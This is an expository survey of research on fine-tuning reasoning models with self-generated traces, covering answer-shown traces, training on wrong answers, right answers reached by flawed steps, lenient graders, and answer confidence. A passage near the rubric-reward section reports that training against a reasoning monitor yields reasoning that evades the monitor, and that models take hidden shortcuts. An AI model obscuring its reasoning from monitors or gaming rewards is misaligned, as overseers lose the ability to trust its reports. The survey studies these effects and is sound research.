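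Lee and colleagues suspected that a model which knows the answer states it early and then argues for it. To measure this, they defined the answer-first rate, the share of traces in which the final answer first appears within the first fifth of the reasoning. For a set of traces C, where pos(c) is the relative position of that first mention in trace c,

$$\text{AFR}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \mathbb{1}[\text{pos}(c) < 0.2]$$

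The rate was 26.6% for the answer-blind traces and 47.4% for the answer-shown ones. Even the answer-blind rate was well above zero, presumably because a short problem may need little work or the right number may turn up early for another reason.

The habit carried over to the tests, where the model saw no answers. The rate there was 36.5% for the answer-blind copy and 48.7% for the answer-shown copy. A model that states an answer before working it out is guessing, and the rest of its trace then follows from the guess. The answer-shown copy's final answer appeared in the first fifth of 74.2% of its wrong solutions and 44.7% of its right ones. This fits the explanation, but there were only 62 wrong solutions, and the model may guess more on harder problems.

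### Changing the instruction or dropping the worst traces

The answer-shown prompt both revealed the answer and asked the model to argue towards it. To separate these effects, Lee and colleagues kept the answer in the prompt and changed the instruction. When they told the model to derive the result from scratch and reveal it only at the end, the trained copy scored 90.7%, recovering nearly three quarters of the lost accuracy. Two more neutral instructions led to 93.7% and 94.3%. Most of the harm therefore came from asking for a justification, and seeing the answer did little damage by itself. An answer-blind copy trained with the same software settings as the two neutral ones scored 96.2% in a single run, so the remaining loss may be nearer two points than one.

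Lee and colleagues also looked for a fix that would work on existing traces. They divided the 935 answer-shown traces into 438 that stated the answer in the first fifth of the trace and 497 that stated it later or not at all, and trained a copy of the model on each group. The problems in the two groups might also differ, so they trained two more copies on the answer-blind traces for the same two groups of problems.

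| Problems | Answer-blind traces | Answer-shown traces |
|---|---|---|
| Where the answer-shown trace states the answer early | 94.0% | 64.2% |
| Where it states the answer late or never | 94.8% | 86.2% |

A difference-in-differences takes the gap between the two answer-shown copies and subtracts the gap between the two answer-blind ones, which removes the effect of the problems themselves:

$$(86.2 - 64.2) - (94.8 - 94.0) = 22.0 - 0.8 = 21.2$$

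Lee and colleagues report 16.9 points as their main result. Both numbers are right, because the scores in the table come from one training run, the one with the largest effect, and 16.9 is the average of three. In the three runs, the late group beat the early group by 22.0, 13.2 and 18.0 points, an average of 17.7, and subtracting the same 0.8 gives 16.9.

Dropping the traces with early answers is thus an easy but partial fix. The copy trained on the remaining traces still scored 8.6 points below its answer-blind counterpart.

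Lee and colleagues got a slightly better result with a smaller cut, deleting only the line that first stated the answer from each of the 438 early-answer traces. That line was typically about 1.4% of the text. A copy trained on the shortened traces scored 88.8% instead of 64.2%. At least in this run, those lines had caused more than four fifths of the drop in score.

### How far the result extends

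Across eight reasoning models from four families, each trained on its own traces, the loss ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points on MATH-500. It was larger in models whose answer-first rate rose more when they saw the answer, with a correlation of 0.96. Researchers can therefore screen a model before training it by having it write a small batch of traces with and without the answers. For Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron-8B, Lee and colleagues predicted a loss of 17.4 points and then measured 17.6. They left out a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, because both of its trained copies fell below 5%.

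Answer-blind training did not always improve models either. With it, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on R1's traces rose from 79.6% to 89.7%, but a similar Llama model fell from 77.8% to 65.8%. Five of the eight models scored lower after training, although Qwen3-8B dropped only 0.1 points. Most of these results come from single runs. A strong model has little to learn from its own correct solutions, and fine-tuning can make it worse at what it already does well.

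STaR showed the model the correct answer only for problems it had failed, so Lee and colleagues tested that arrangement too. They trained Qwen3-8B on the successful traces it wrote without seeing the answer, plus traces written with the answer shown for the problems it had failed, which made up 45.8% of the total. It scored 91.2%, compared with 95.2% when trained on the successful traces alone. Adding the answer-shown traces lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 1.5 points.

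Zelikman and colleagues had found the opposite. Their fix added 3.7 points on CSQA. The difference in tasks may explain this. CSQA is multiple choice, and Lee and colleagues found no clear harm on multiple-choice tasks from traces the model wrote with the answer shown. In the addition task, the trace had to follow a fixed layout with one line for each pair of digits, so the model had to write out the calculation even when it could see the sum. Competition mathematics has no fixed layout that requires this. The models also differ. GPT-J was weak enough to benefit from almost any extra trace, while Qwen3-8B had a lot of skill to lose.

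### Training on traces with wrong answers

A trace may be good to train on even if its answer is wrong. Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B answer 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, which gave 22,222 traces with right answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. They fine-tuned several models on each set separately. The table shows the models' average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Model | Before training | Right-answer traces | Wrong-answer traces |
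|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% |

Overall, training on the wrong-answer traces kept 94.7% of the gain. The share ranged from slightly over 100% for Qwen3-4B to 79% for Llama. The wrong-answer set is also 16% larger and has a higher proportion of hard problems, because those produce more wrong answers. Either difference could have made up for some of the harm from the mistakes.

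Yu and colleagues argue that the models learned a way of working rather than a set of facts. One of their examples is the product 8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 × ... × 2008/2004. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves 502. A trace with the wrong answer uses this cancellation correctly but starts counting at 2 instead of 1 and gets 503/2. Apart from that slip, it is a good demonstration of how to solve the problem.

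The results on repeated attempts support this view. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 6.9% of problems on an average attempt but 50.5% at least once in 16 attempts. Training on traces with right answers raised these figures to 26.5% and 57.5%, and training on traces with wrong answers raised them to 25.9% and 56.1%. Training mostly made the model more reliable at using skills it already had. Models trained on wrong answers also improved on the problems they had trained on. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 21.5 points on those problems, compared with 23.3 points after training on right answers, so it evidently had not memorised the wrong answers.

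The fewer right-answer traces there were, the more it helped to add wrong-answer ones. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 20.4% when trained on only 512 right-answer traces, and 26.4% when five wrong-answer traces were added for each right one. The additions also made the training set six times as large, so the gain may come from having more text.

### How much error is too much

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their wrong traces were nearly right. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested worse ones in *Shape of Thought*. They had a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model write traces for the MATH training problems, along with a further set that was wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas. They then fine-tuned the much smaller Gemma-2-2B on different mixtures of these traces.

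| Training traces | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Written by people | 17% |
| Generated, right answers | 23% |
| Generated, wrong answers | 19% |
| Right answers, with 25% of traces wholly wrong | 18% |
| Right answers, with 50% wholly wrong | 14% |
| Right answers, with 75% wholly wrong | 12% |
| All wholly wrong | 8% |

Before any training, the model had solved 12% of these problems without examples. Training on ordinary wrong-answer traces therefore improved it, while training on wholly wrong ones made it worse. Chandra and colleagues read ten of the ordinary wrong-answer traces and judged that six had only minor flaws.

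Training on correct human solutions led to lower scores than training on generated traces with wrong answers. The two-point gap on MATH-500 is only about ten problems, but on GSM8K the same model scored 40% with wrong-answer traces and 29% with human solutions. Chandra and colleagues think that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own. When they had the large Gemma model paraphrase the human solutions, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for the 9-billion-parameter version. Generating traces can therefore save labour and may also produce training text that suits the model better.

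Right answers mattered much more on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Gemma-2-2B scored 36% after training on traces with right answers and 16% after training on traces with wrong ones. Two other models showed similar gaps. Countdown needs an exact sequence of operations, so a model can learn less from an attempt that nearly works. The 94.7% that Yu and colleagues measured may not carry over to such tasks.

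### Traces that belong to another problem

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University went further and trained models on traces that had nothing to do with the question (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Semantics*). The group used mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. A standard search algorithm called A* solves a maze by exploring the most promising cells first, and its log of the cells it visits can serve as a reasoning trace. A program can check every line of this log, which it can't do for a trace in ordinary language.

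The researchers trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes. A model trained only on solutions found a valid path through 10.0% of new mazes. A model trained with the correct log before each solution solved 79.9%. They then shuffled the logs, so that each maze came with the log of a different maze followed by its own correct path. A model trained on this data solved 83.3%, although none of its traces were valid for the maze it was solving. With another type of maze, full of open spaces and loops, the model trained on shuffled logs solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for the one trained on correct logs.

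Reinforcement learning on final answers raised accuracy in both models but didn't make their traces more valid. The shuffled model's accuracy rose from 83.3% to 99.5%, and it still produced no valid traces. The accuracy of the model trained on correct logs of the open mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than meaning. Accuracy fell when they shuffled a small share of the traces, then recovered as that share approached 100%. A model that always sees irrelevant traces can learn to disregard their content, but if some are relevant and others aren't, it can't tell which to use. This doesn't explain why irrelevant traces would help at all. The model may use the extra tokens for computation that the text doesn't reveal. Writing dots before its answer didn't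 help LaMDA, but it had never been trained to do so.

These were small models trained on one artificial task with a rigid format. Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar results after fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the mazes, but shuffled traces might not work for word problems or programming.

### Why a wrong answer can do less harm than a shown one

Yu and colleagues' findings are compatible with Lee and colleagues' because the answer check covers only a trace's final answer, while the harm from traces the model produced when given the answer came from how it wrote them.

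A model that doesn't know the answer has to search for it by trying an approach, working through the consequences and perhaps starting again. Even if a late mistake makes the answer wrong, most of the trace still shows a real search. If the model already knows the answer, it can skip the search and write a plausible route to it. Answer-blind traces r come from p(r | x), where the model has only the question x, as it will when it answers new questions after training. Answer-shown traces come from p(r | x, y), where it also has the answer y.

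The missing search probably explains only part of the damage. Deleting one line from each early-answer trace repaired most of it, so the rest of the text must have contained a fair amount of usable reasoning. The traces did the most harm by giving the model examples of stating an answer before deriving it.

The maze results show that the steps in a trace don't always need to be sound for the problem at hand. But the shuffled logs never revealed the solution, and a correct path always followed them. Chandra and colleagues' invented traces, by contrast, led to wrong answers, so a model trained on them had no correct steps or answers to learn from.

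The models' starting scores also matter. Yu and colleagues trained models that initially scored between 7% and 20% and had much to gain from any orderly demonstration, while Qwen3-8B was already at 95%. The weaker 7-billion-parameter model in Lee and colleagues' tests did improve on answer-shown traces, from 79.6% to 82.4%, but by much less than on answer-blind ones. None of these studies made the direct comparison of training the same model on wrong answer-blind traces and on right answer-shown traces for the same problems.

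The simplest way to handle problems that the model can't solve is to leave them out. Yu and colleagues trained two larger Qwen3 models only on problems that those models already solved at least seven times out of eight, and the gains were close to those from 3,000 randomly chosen problems. They also found that 500 problems with 128 attempts each worked about as well as 16,000 with four attempts each, so people need to supply far fewer questions with known answers.

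Reinforcement learning makes better use of hard problems, since the model can learn from even one success in 16 attempts made without seeing the answer. If a team must show the answer, it can tell the model to derive the result first. Before training on the traces, it can check how often they still state the answer ahead of the derivation.

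## Right answers reached by wrong steps, and how to catch them

A false positive is a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning and so passes an answer check. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes several in full. One, from the small mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, contains two flawed steps.

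### Two flawed steps and a right answer

The problem writes the cube root of 2 as a continued fraction, in which every letter stands for a positive whole number, and asks for b:

$$\sqrt[3]{2} = a + \cfrac{1}{b + \cfrac{1}{c + \cfrac{1}{d + \cdots}}}$$

The trace goes like this:

1. The cube root of 2 is about 1.25992, so a is 1.
2. Subtracting 1 and taking the reciprocal gives 1/(∛2 − 1), which equals ∛4 + ∛2 + 1.
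3. That sum is about 3.31758, so b is 3.
4. To confirm this, the model starts on the next term, then breaks off and asserts that the process repeats in a similar way.

The sum in step 3 should be about 3.84732. The correct and incorrect sums both begin with 3, so the mistake doesn't affect b. Step 4 makes a false claim and confirms nothing. The next term, c, is 1, because 1/0.84732 is about 1.18. If the question had asked for c, the wrong sum would have led to 1/0.31758, or about 3.15, and the model would have answered 3.

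Some false positives contain no wrong calculation, so checking the arithmetic would not catch them. For one AIME problem, Llama 3.1 70B wrote seven steps that only describe work to be done, such as deriving a formula and simplifying it, then gave the right answer, 245, without doing any of that work. In another problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| for a quadratic ax² + bx + c that stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. It assumed convenient values at three points, found a quadratic for which the sum is 17, and gave that as the maximum without showing that no larger value is possible.

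### How often it happens

In this Microsoft Research Asia study, people checked the solutions step by step for skipped reasoning, faulty logic, wrong calculations and misunderstood concepts. They could ignore minor slips that didn't affect the answer, a rule that doesn't fit well with the cube-root example. For Qwen2.5-Math-72B, Wang and colleagues found more false positives on harder problem sets. Sampling more solutions and picking the best did not eliminate them.

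Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted the flaws in solutions that reached right answers into six kinds. The solutions came from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with reinforcement learning on final answers alone.

| Kind of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored conditions | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
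| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then concluding "for all n" | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing x = 1003 after some confused steps, with no derivation | 21 |
| Unproved assumptions | Assuming that the largest triangle is equilateral | 18 |
| Errors that don't affect the answer | Finding −5 instead of 5 when only the size matters | 15 |

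The miracle steps may come from memory. Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most probable answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% for solutions with other kinds of flaw. This is only a correlation, but it suggests the model could sometimes reach the answer without the derivation.

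Two studies cover newer models. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) counted solutions in which a shortcut, such as a guess, a numerical search or a formula recalled from memory, replaces the step that the problem is meant to test. A panel of three models judged 3,528 solutions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) looked for any false statement in solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. This study combined physicists' work with a debate between two models, and the lead author settled disagreements.

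| Study | Model | Problems | Flawed share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | AIME 2022–2024 | 16.0% (4 of 25) |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Oat-Zero | AIME 2022–2024 | 25.9% (7 of 27) |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | AIME 2022–2024 | 2.9% (2 of 69) |
| Mang and colleagues | GPT-5 | 32 selected contest problems | 13.8% (4 of 29) |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32 selected contest problems | 29.6% (8 of 27) |
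| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 32 selected contest problems | 42.3% (11 of 26) |
| | o4-mini | 32 selected contest problems | 48.0% (12 of 25) |
| Ren and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hard maths, physics and chemistry | 8.2% |
| | GPT-5.5 | Hard maths, physics and chemistry | 21.0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Hard maths, physics and chemistry | 23.7% |
| | GPT-4.1 | Hard maths, physics and chemistry | 44.1% |
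| Yeadon and colleagues | Three frontier models together | Hard physics | 15.6% (24 of 154) |

These rates don't measure the same thing. The Oat-Zero model, which learned from final answers alone, did worse than its sibling by only three solutions. The low rate for the DeepSeek model covers only its final write-ups, and many of those left out so much that the readers couldn't verify them. Mang and colleagues chose their 32 problems because the small Qwen3 model had solved them only by flawed reasoning, so the rates they found are probably higher than they would be on ordinary problems.

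Ren and colleagues' definition is also broad. In one of their examples, a model has to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimates their size, tests the odd numbers nearby and multiplies candidates until the product matches. This skips the intended method but still proves the answer, because a number has only one factorisation into primes.

Experts labelled 300 solutions to test the panel, which missed 39% of the expert-confirmed shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues call all their rates lower bounds because misses outnumbered false alarms in that sample. But with the same error rates, false alarms would outnumber misses wherever fewer than about 30% of solutions used shortcuts, so the smaller rates they report could be too high.

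Difficulty has a much clearer effect. The panel flagged 2.2% of all solutions, right or wrong, on textbook problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam.

Most of the flaws that Yeadon and colleagues found were harmless. Of the 24 traces, 8 had errors in a line of thought that the model dropped or repaired, 7 had errors in side remarks, and 7 had slips too small to change the result. Only 2 reached the right answer without a valid argument. One of these 2 questions asked whether a mute raises or lowers a certain frequency of a violin. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls. Amplitude is a different quantity, but the answer was right because the frequency happens to fall too.

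### More right answers, more false steps

Training on traces that pass an answer check can improve a model's answers while making its reasoning less accurate. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) used distillation, which means training a small model on a stronger one's output. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 write two traces for each of 10,178 medical exam questions, then trained Qwen3-8B on them.

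On 1,273 test questions, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.1% when the most common of 64 answers was scored. Jiang and colleagues then had another model, Kimi-K2.6, judge the traces. They gave it the question, the correct answer and one step at a time, and told it to ignore tone and confidence. The share of steps with a factual error rose from 30.6% before training to 50.3% after it. Among steps that propose or weigh a diagnosis, the share rose from 31.1% to 61.8%.

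The doubling of errors in diagnostic steps is not well supported. A judge that knows the right diagnosis may mark a step as false merely for considering another one, so Jiang and colleagues repeated the test on 500 questions without showing the judge the answer. The overall error rate still rose, from 28.8% to 46.2%, but the rate in diagnostic steps rose only from 33.2% to 43.3%, a change that could be due to chance (p = 0.071). Two clinicians also labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them, and each found about 13 points more errors after training, so the overall rise is well supported.

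In the published counts, errors per question rose from about 2.4 to 3.2 even though the trained model wrote shorter traces, so the higher error rate was not just a result of having fewer steps. Checking final answers would not have removed the problem, because the error rate also rose from 22.1% to 37.5% on the 784 questions that both versions answered correctly. On one of these questions, the trained model confused an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it.

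Answers can improve in this way because choosing an option requires much less than explaining it. For 123 of the 159 questions that the model newly got right, the correct option was already its second most common answer, so a small shift in votes was enough. The model had also learned to write like a stronger one without having all the knowledge needed to do so accurately.

Part of the damage came from answer-shown traces, which made up only 4.3% of the training data. When Jiang and colleagues left them out, the increase in errors on 500 questions fell from 16.0 to 11.8 points. The effect also depends on the model and the task. Qwen3-32B's error rate rose less, from 22.8% to 30.6%. Mistral-7B was weak at medicine to begin with, and its error rate fell from 56.5% to 49.1%. The error rate did not rise on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions with short explanations closely tied to the answers.

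### Graders lean towards right answers

A model can grade the steps to catch these errors, but it tends to be lenient when the final answer is right. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of mathematics solutions with correct answers but invalid reasoning. They removed a fact from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step or replaced the argument with a circular one. Graders marked each solution from 0 to 3, and any mark below 3 counted as noticing the flaw.

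The models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems but were much worse at grading the flawed solutions. Claude Fable 5 did best, grading 83.4% correctly, compared with 51.6% for GPT-5 and 25.2% for the older o1. The 195 human participants solved 80.8% of their problems and graded 74.5% of the flawed solutions correctly, a gap of about 6 points. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the people saw only problems based on GSM8K, while the models were also tested on harder ones from MATH. People were close to chance when the flaw was a missing step.

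In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The flawed solution gives 20 trucks as the answer, citing a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and a "Law of Categorical Consistency". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with the equation t + 2t = 60. The solution doesn't contain that equation, though it does include a statement in words that 20 and its double make 60.

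Sun and colleagues tested whether the right answer caused this leniency. In four open models, they took cases where the model had accepted a flawed solution and replaced the model's internal representation of the answer with that of a number one higher. Between 52% and 86% of the verdicts changed, even though the reasoning was the same.

Showing the grader the correct answer doesn't solve the problem. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models grade the physics traces with and without it. With the answer, the share of wrong-answer traces they caught rose by 30 percentage points, since they could compare the two answers. The share they caught of traces with a right answer and a flawed step fell by 8 points, although with only 24 such traces this could be chance. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly found that, in 11 of 12 comparisons across four other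 models, knowing the answer made no significant difference to the models' ability to find faulty steps.

A wrong answer key seriously harms grading. When Yeadon and colleagues presented a trace's own wrong answer as the correct one, the share of these flawed traces that graders flagged was 39 percentage points lower than with no key. In 98 of the 177 cases where a grader had earlier found the exact step at which the reasoning first went wrong, it now passed the trace. When given a false key for a sound trace, the graders often invented an error somewhere in the middle. Of 99 questions that the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had a key that was incorrect or made no physical sense.

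### Comparing traces and linking steps

If a mistake occurs in only one of several traces, comparing them can expose it. Ling and colleagues built a method called CRAFT on this idea:

1. The model writes five traces for the same problem.
2. A program collects the terms that recur across the traces and scores each step by how much its wording overlaps with them. It removes any step that scores more than one standard deviation below the average.
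3. The model turns each trace into a graph, with a link from each step to those that depend on it. The program merges the five graphs and drops links with little support.
4. The model writes a new trace in the order of the merged graph, and each step's prompt includes the earlier steps it depends on.

With GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, CRAFT scored 55.5% on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. Taking the most common answer across several traces scored 48.8%, and using a single ordinary trace scored 33.7%. CRAFT also scored 48.8% when it started from one trace and had no others to compare it with, so most of its gain over an ordinary trace came from reorganising and rewriting the trace.

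Ling and colleagues scored the new traces automatically for qualities such as fluency and contradictions, so the number of remaining false steps is unknown. The filter in step 2 compares words, so it could keep a step with familiar wording and one wrong number, or discard a correct but unusual idea. If most of the traces share a mistake, the method may strengthen it.

Linking steps to their premises can reveal other faults, such as a circular argument, a conclusion with no support, or steps in the wrong order. The models that Sun and colleagues tested caught most circular arguments but often missed deleted or shuffled steps. Models seem able to find the links, at least in tidy material. On 500 logic problems with known proofs, three OpenAI models recovered every link in most cases. Removing the graph from CRAFT lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 9.5 points. But a link shows only what a step depends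 on, so it would not reveal the error in the cube-root trace, where the sum depends on the right two numbers but is still wrong.

### Graders trained on steps and rubrics

A process reward model is a model trained to score each step of a solution. Mang and colleagues compared one, ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, with two alternatives. One was an ordinary Qwen3-4B model with a list of the six kinds of flaw in its prompt. The other was their own rubric model, which scores a whole solution from 0 to 10 against criteria written for that problem. They measured how well each one found false positives with the F1 score:

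$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

P is the share of flagged solutions that are flawed, and R is the share of flawed solutions that the grader flags. The process reward model scored 0.38, the prompted model 0.55 and the rubric model 0.69. Even so, 17.6% of the solutions that the rubric model gave full marks were flawed.

The process reward model's weak result fits Sun and colleagues' finding that such models make similar mistakes on their dataset. One likely reason is the training data. Wang and colleagues point out that some methods label a step as good if continuing from it leads to the right answer. By that standard, the wrong sum in the cube-root trace could count as a good step.

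To build the rubric model, Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write criteria for each problem, such as checking that a denominator isn't zero. Gemini then scored sample solutions, and a 4-billion-parameter model learned to predict its scores. They used those predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. This led to 50 miracle steps, compared with 175 when they rewarded only final answers. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which they attributed to the longer, fuller derivations.

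On the 2024 AIME, the share of problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% with the old model to 62.6% with the new one. Gemini judged whether each solution was sound, and wrongly approving just one of the 1,024 attempts is enough to count a problem as solved. The improvement is probably real, because Gemini judged both models and a manual check found no bias towards the new one, but the exact percentages are less certain. The method also works only on problems that Gemini can solve.

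Rewarding or penalising the content of a reasoning trace can also lead a model to keep taking shortcuts that its trace no longer reveals. Yeadon and colleagues cite *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), which found that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning produces reasoning that evades the monitor. A rubric reward also depends on the trace's text, so a team that uses one should check for hidden shortcuts with a grader that wasn't used in training.

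Someone who only needs a batch of traces can more simply ask for sound reasoning in the prompt and discard what fails. Ren and colleagues told three strong models to avoid shortcuts and let them decline any problem they couldn't solve rigorously. With the strictest prompt, the share of solutions with shortcuts fell from 22.3% to 6.9%. Right answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but right answers without shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. The models declined 22.5% of the problems, which matters little when there are plenty of others.

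### Checks by computer

A program can check a step by recomputing a sum or running a piece of code, and a correct final answer doesn't make the check less strict. Such a check would have caught the cube-root error but not the missing argument about the maximum of 17.

To guarantee that every step is valid, the whole argument has to be written in a formal language such as Lean, where a program accepts a proof only if each step follows from the ones before. This rules out right answers reached by wrong steps. Wang and colleagues (2025) saw translating ordinary mathematics into such a language as the main obstacle. Models have become much better at it since, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question, because a valid proof of a slightly different statement is no use. The approach also does little for medical traces, where most errors are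 false claims about the world.

### An order for checking a batch

These checks differ greatly in cost, so it makes sense to run the cheap ones first.

1. Check a sample of the answer key. A wrong key rejects good traces, keeps bad ones and misleads any grader that sees it.
2. Run the answer check. Set aside multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions for closer reading, because a guess often passes.
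3. Recompute the arithmetic, run any code, and use formal proof where the material allows it.
4. Have a strong model from a different family grade the remaining traces without seeing the answer. It should name the first false or unsupported step. In Yeadon and colleagues' test, Claude Fable 5 flagged 73% of the flawed traces and only 4% of the sound ones under these conditions, while the weakest graders did little better than chance.
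5. Have someone who knows the subject read a random sample of the traces that passed.

The last step is necessary because a grader always leaves some flawed traces behind. Suppose that a share f of the traces is flawed, and that the grader misses a share m of these and wrongly rejects a share w of the sound ones. The flawed share of what remains is

$$\frac{fm}{fm + (1-f)(1-w)}$$

If 20% of the traces are flawed and the grader is as accurate as Ren and colleagues' panel (m = 0.39, w = 0.17), about 10.5% of the traces it keeps are flawed, and it discards about a quarter of the batch.

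A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of how many traces are flawed. If a reader finds no flaws in 60 randomly chosen traces, the true rate of flawed traces is probably below 5% (with 95% confidence). A prompt with eight worked examples doesn't need sampling, since a person can read them all. For training data, the acceptable rate depends on the use. A few arithmetic slips may do little harm to a model that is learning to solve problems, but if people will read the traces as medical explanations, even 5% may be too many. If the rate is too high for the intended use, the reader should add a check for the most common kind of flaw at step 3 or 4, then draw a fresh sample from the traces that pass.

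## How a wrong step leads to a confident wrong answer

The probability a model assigns to its own answer is an unreliable warning of errors, because after a reasoning trace it largely reflects how well the answer fits the trace. If the trace contains a wrong step, a wrong answer may fit it very well and so get a high probability. The model computes this probability anyway, whereas checking the trace's steps takes readers, programs or other models.

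### Measuring confidence

Token confidence is the probability the model assigns to the words of its final answer. For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability of one letter. For a longer answer, the simplest method multiplies the token probabilities, so two tokens at 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. Token confidence is separate from stated confidence, which is the figure a model outputs when asked how likely its answer is to be right.

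A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its rate of correct answers. Of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8, about 80% should be right. Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far a model falls short of this. It sorts N answers into groups with similar confidence, often ten groups, and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\right|$$

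Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, acc(b) is the share that are right, and conf(b) is their average confidence. Suppose a model answers 20 questions, ten with a confidence of 0.9 and ten with 0.6. Six of the first ten are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3. Five of the other ten are right, so their gap is 0.1. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2.

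Confidence scores can have a low ECE and still be poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Relabelling the two groups as 0.6 and 0.5 would reduce the ECE to zero, but the more confident group would still be right only slightly more often than the other. Discarding doubtful answers requires a measure that ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its exact values.

### What happens after a mistake

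Once a wrong step is in the trace, the model may ignore it, correct it or build on it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives examples of all three. In one logic puzzle, the correct order of three items from left to right is A, B, C, but the researchers altered a step to place A to the right of C. Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, then gave the order as C, A, B, which fits the altered step but contradicts the fact that B is to the left of C.

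A model may build on a wrong result even when its own working points to the right one. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 solve arithmetic problems, then changed digits in the results at the end of its calculations but left the steps unchanged. They gave several reasoning models the question along with the altered trace, which they introduced as the model's previous thought. They counted only problems that the model could solve without the trace.

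One problem was 38,697,082 × 4,133,991. The product is 159,973,388,714,262, but the altered trace had one digit changed, giving 159,973,389,714,262, which is a million too high. R1 worked through the multiplication again and got every partial sum right up to 159,973,350,017,180, with only 38,697,082 left to add. It then wrote the altered product as the total.

Cui and colleagues also tried six word problems with one digit changed in each. R1 and two other Chinese models, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao, adopted the altered result in every counted case. OpenAI's o1 did so in about a third of cases, and its o3-mini never did. R1's result rests on only three problems, because it stopped without answering the others. R1 also spent less time on the problems when it had the altered trace, apparently because it checked the earlier result only briefly.

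Larger changes were easier to catch. One model corrected a total of more than a billion dollars that was off by $3,000. Warnings helped, but not reliably. When the researchers told R1 that its earlier thinking was wrong and started its reply with a sentence saying so, it resisted the altered results in the word problems but did worse than before on multiplication.

This was a small test, and every model received R1's trace, so most of them were not reading their own work. The test also changed results at the end of a calculation, so it doesn't show what happens after an early mistake. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that small changes to a correct first step caused a substantial drop in accuracy. But the researchers made that step wrong by changing the correct answer where it appeared in the text, so the model again read a wrong result as well as an early error.

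*Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) tests how an error's position affects accuracy. The researchers put wrong numbers into solutions to GSM8K problems and had Qwen2.5-7B continue. A wrong number at the second step cut accuracy by 14.64%, while one at the last of four steps cut it by 51.69%. The researchers suggest that the model becomes less likely to change its line of reasoning as it nears the end. A late error also leaves fewer steps in which the model could correct it. If a model had a 20% chance of correcting an error at each later step, an error with four steps to go would survive 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the time, and an error in the last step would always survive.

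An early mistake therefore doesn't necessarily ruin the answer. But if no later step conflicts with it, the model will treat it as given, and the rest of the trace can still be orderly.

### Confidence in the answer or in the trace

Without a trace in front of it, the chance that a model ends up with answer a to question x depends on all the traces it might write:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

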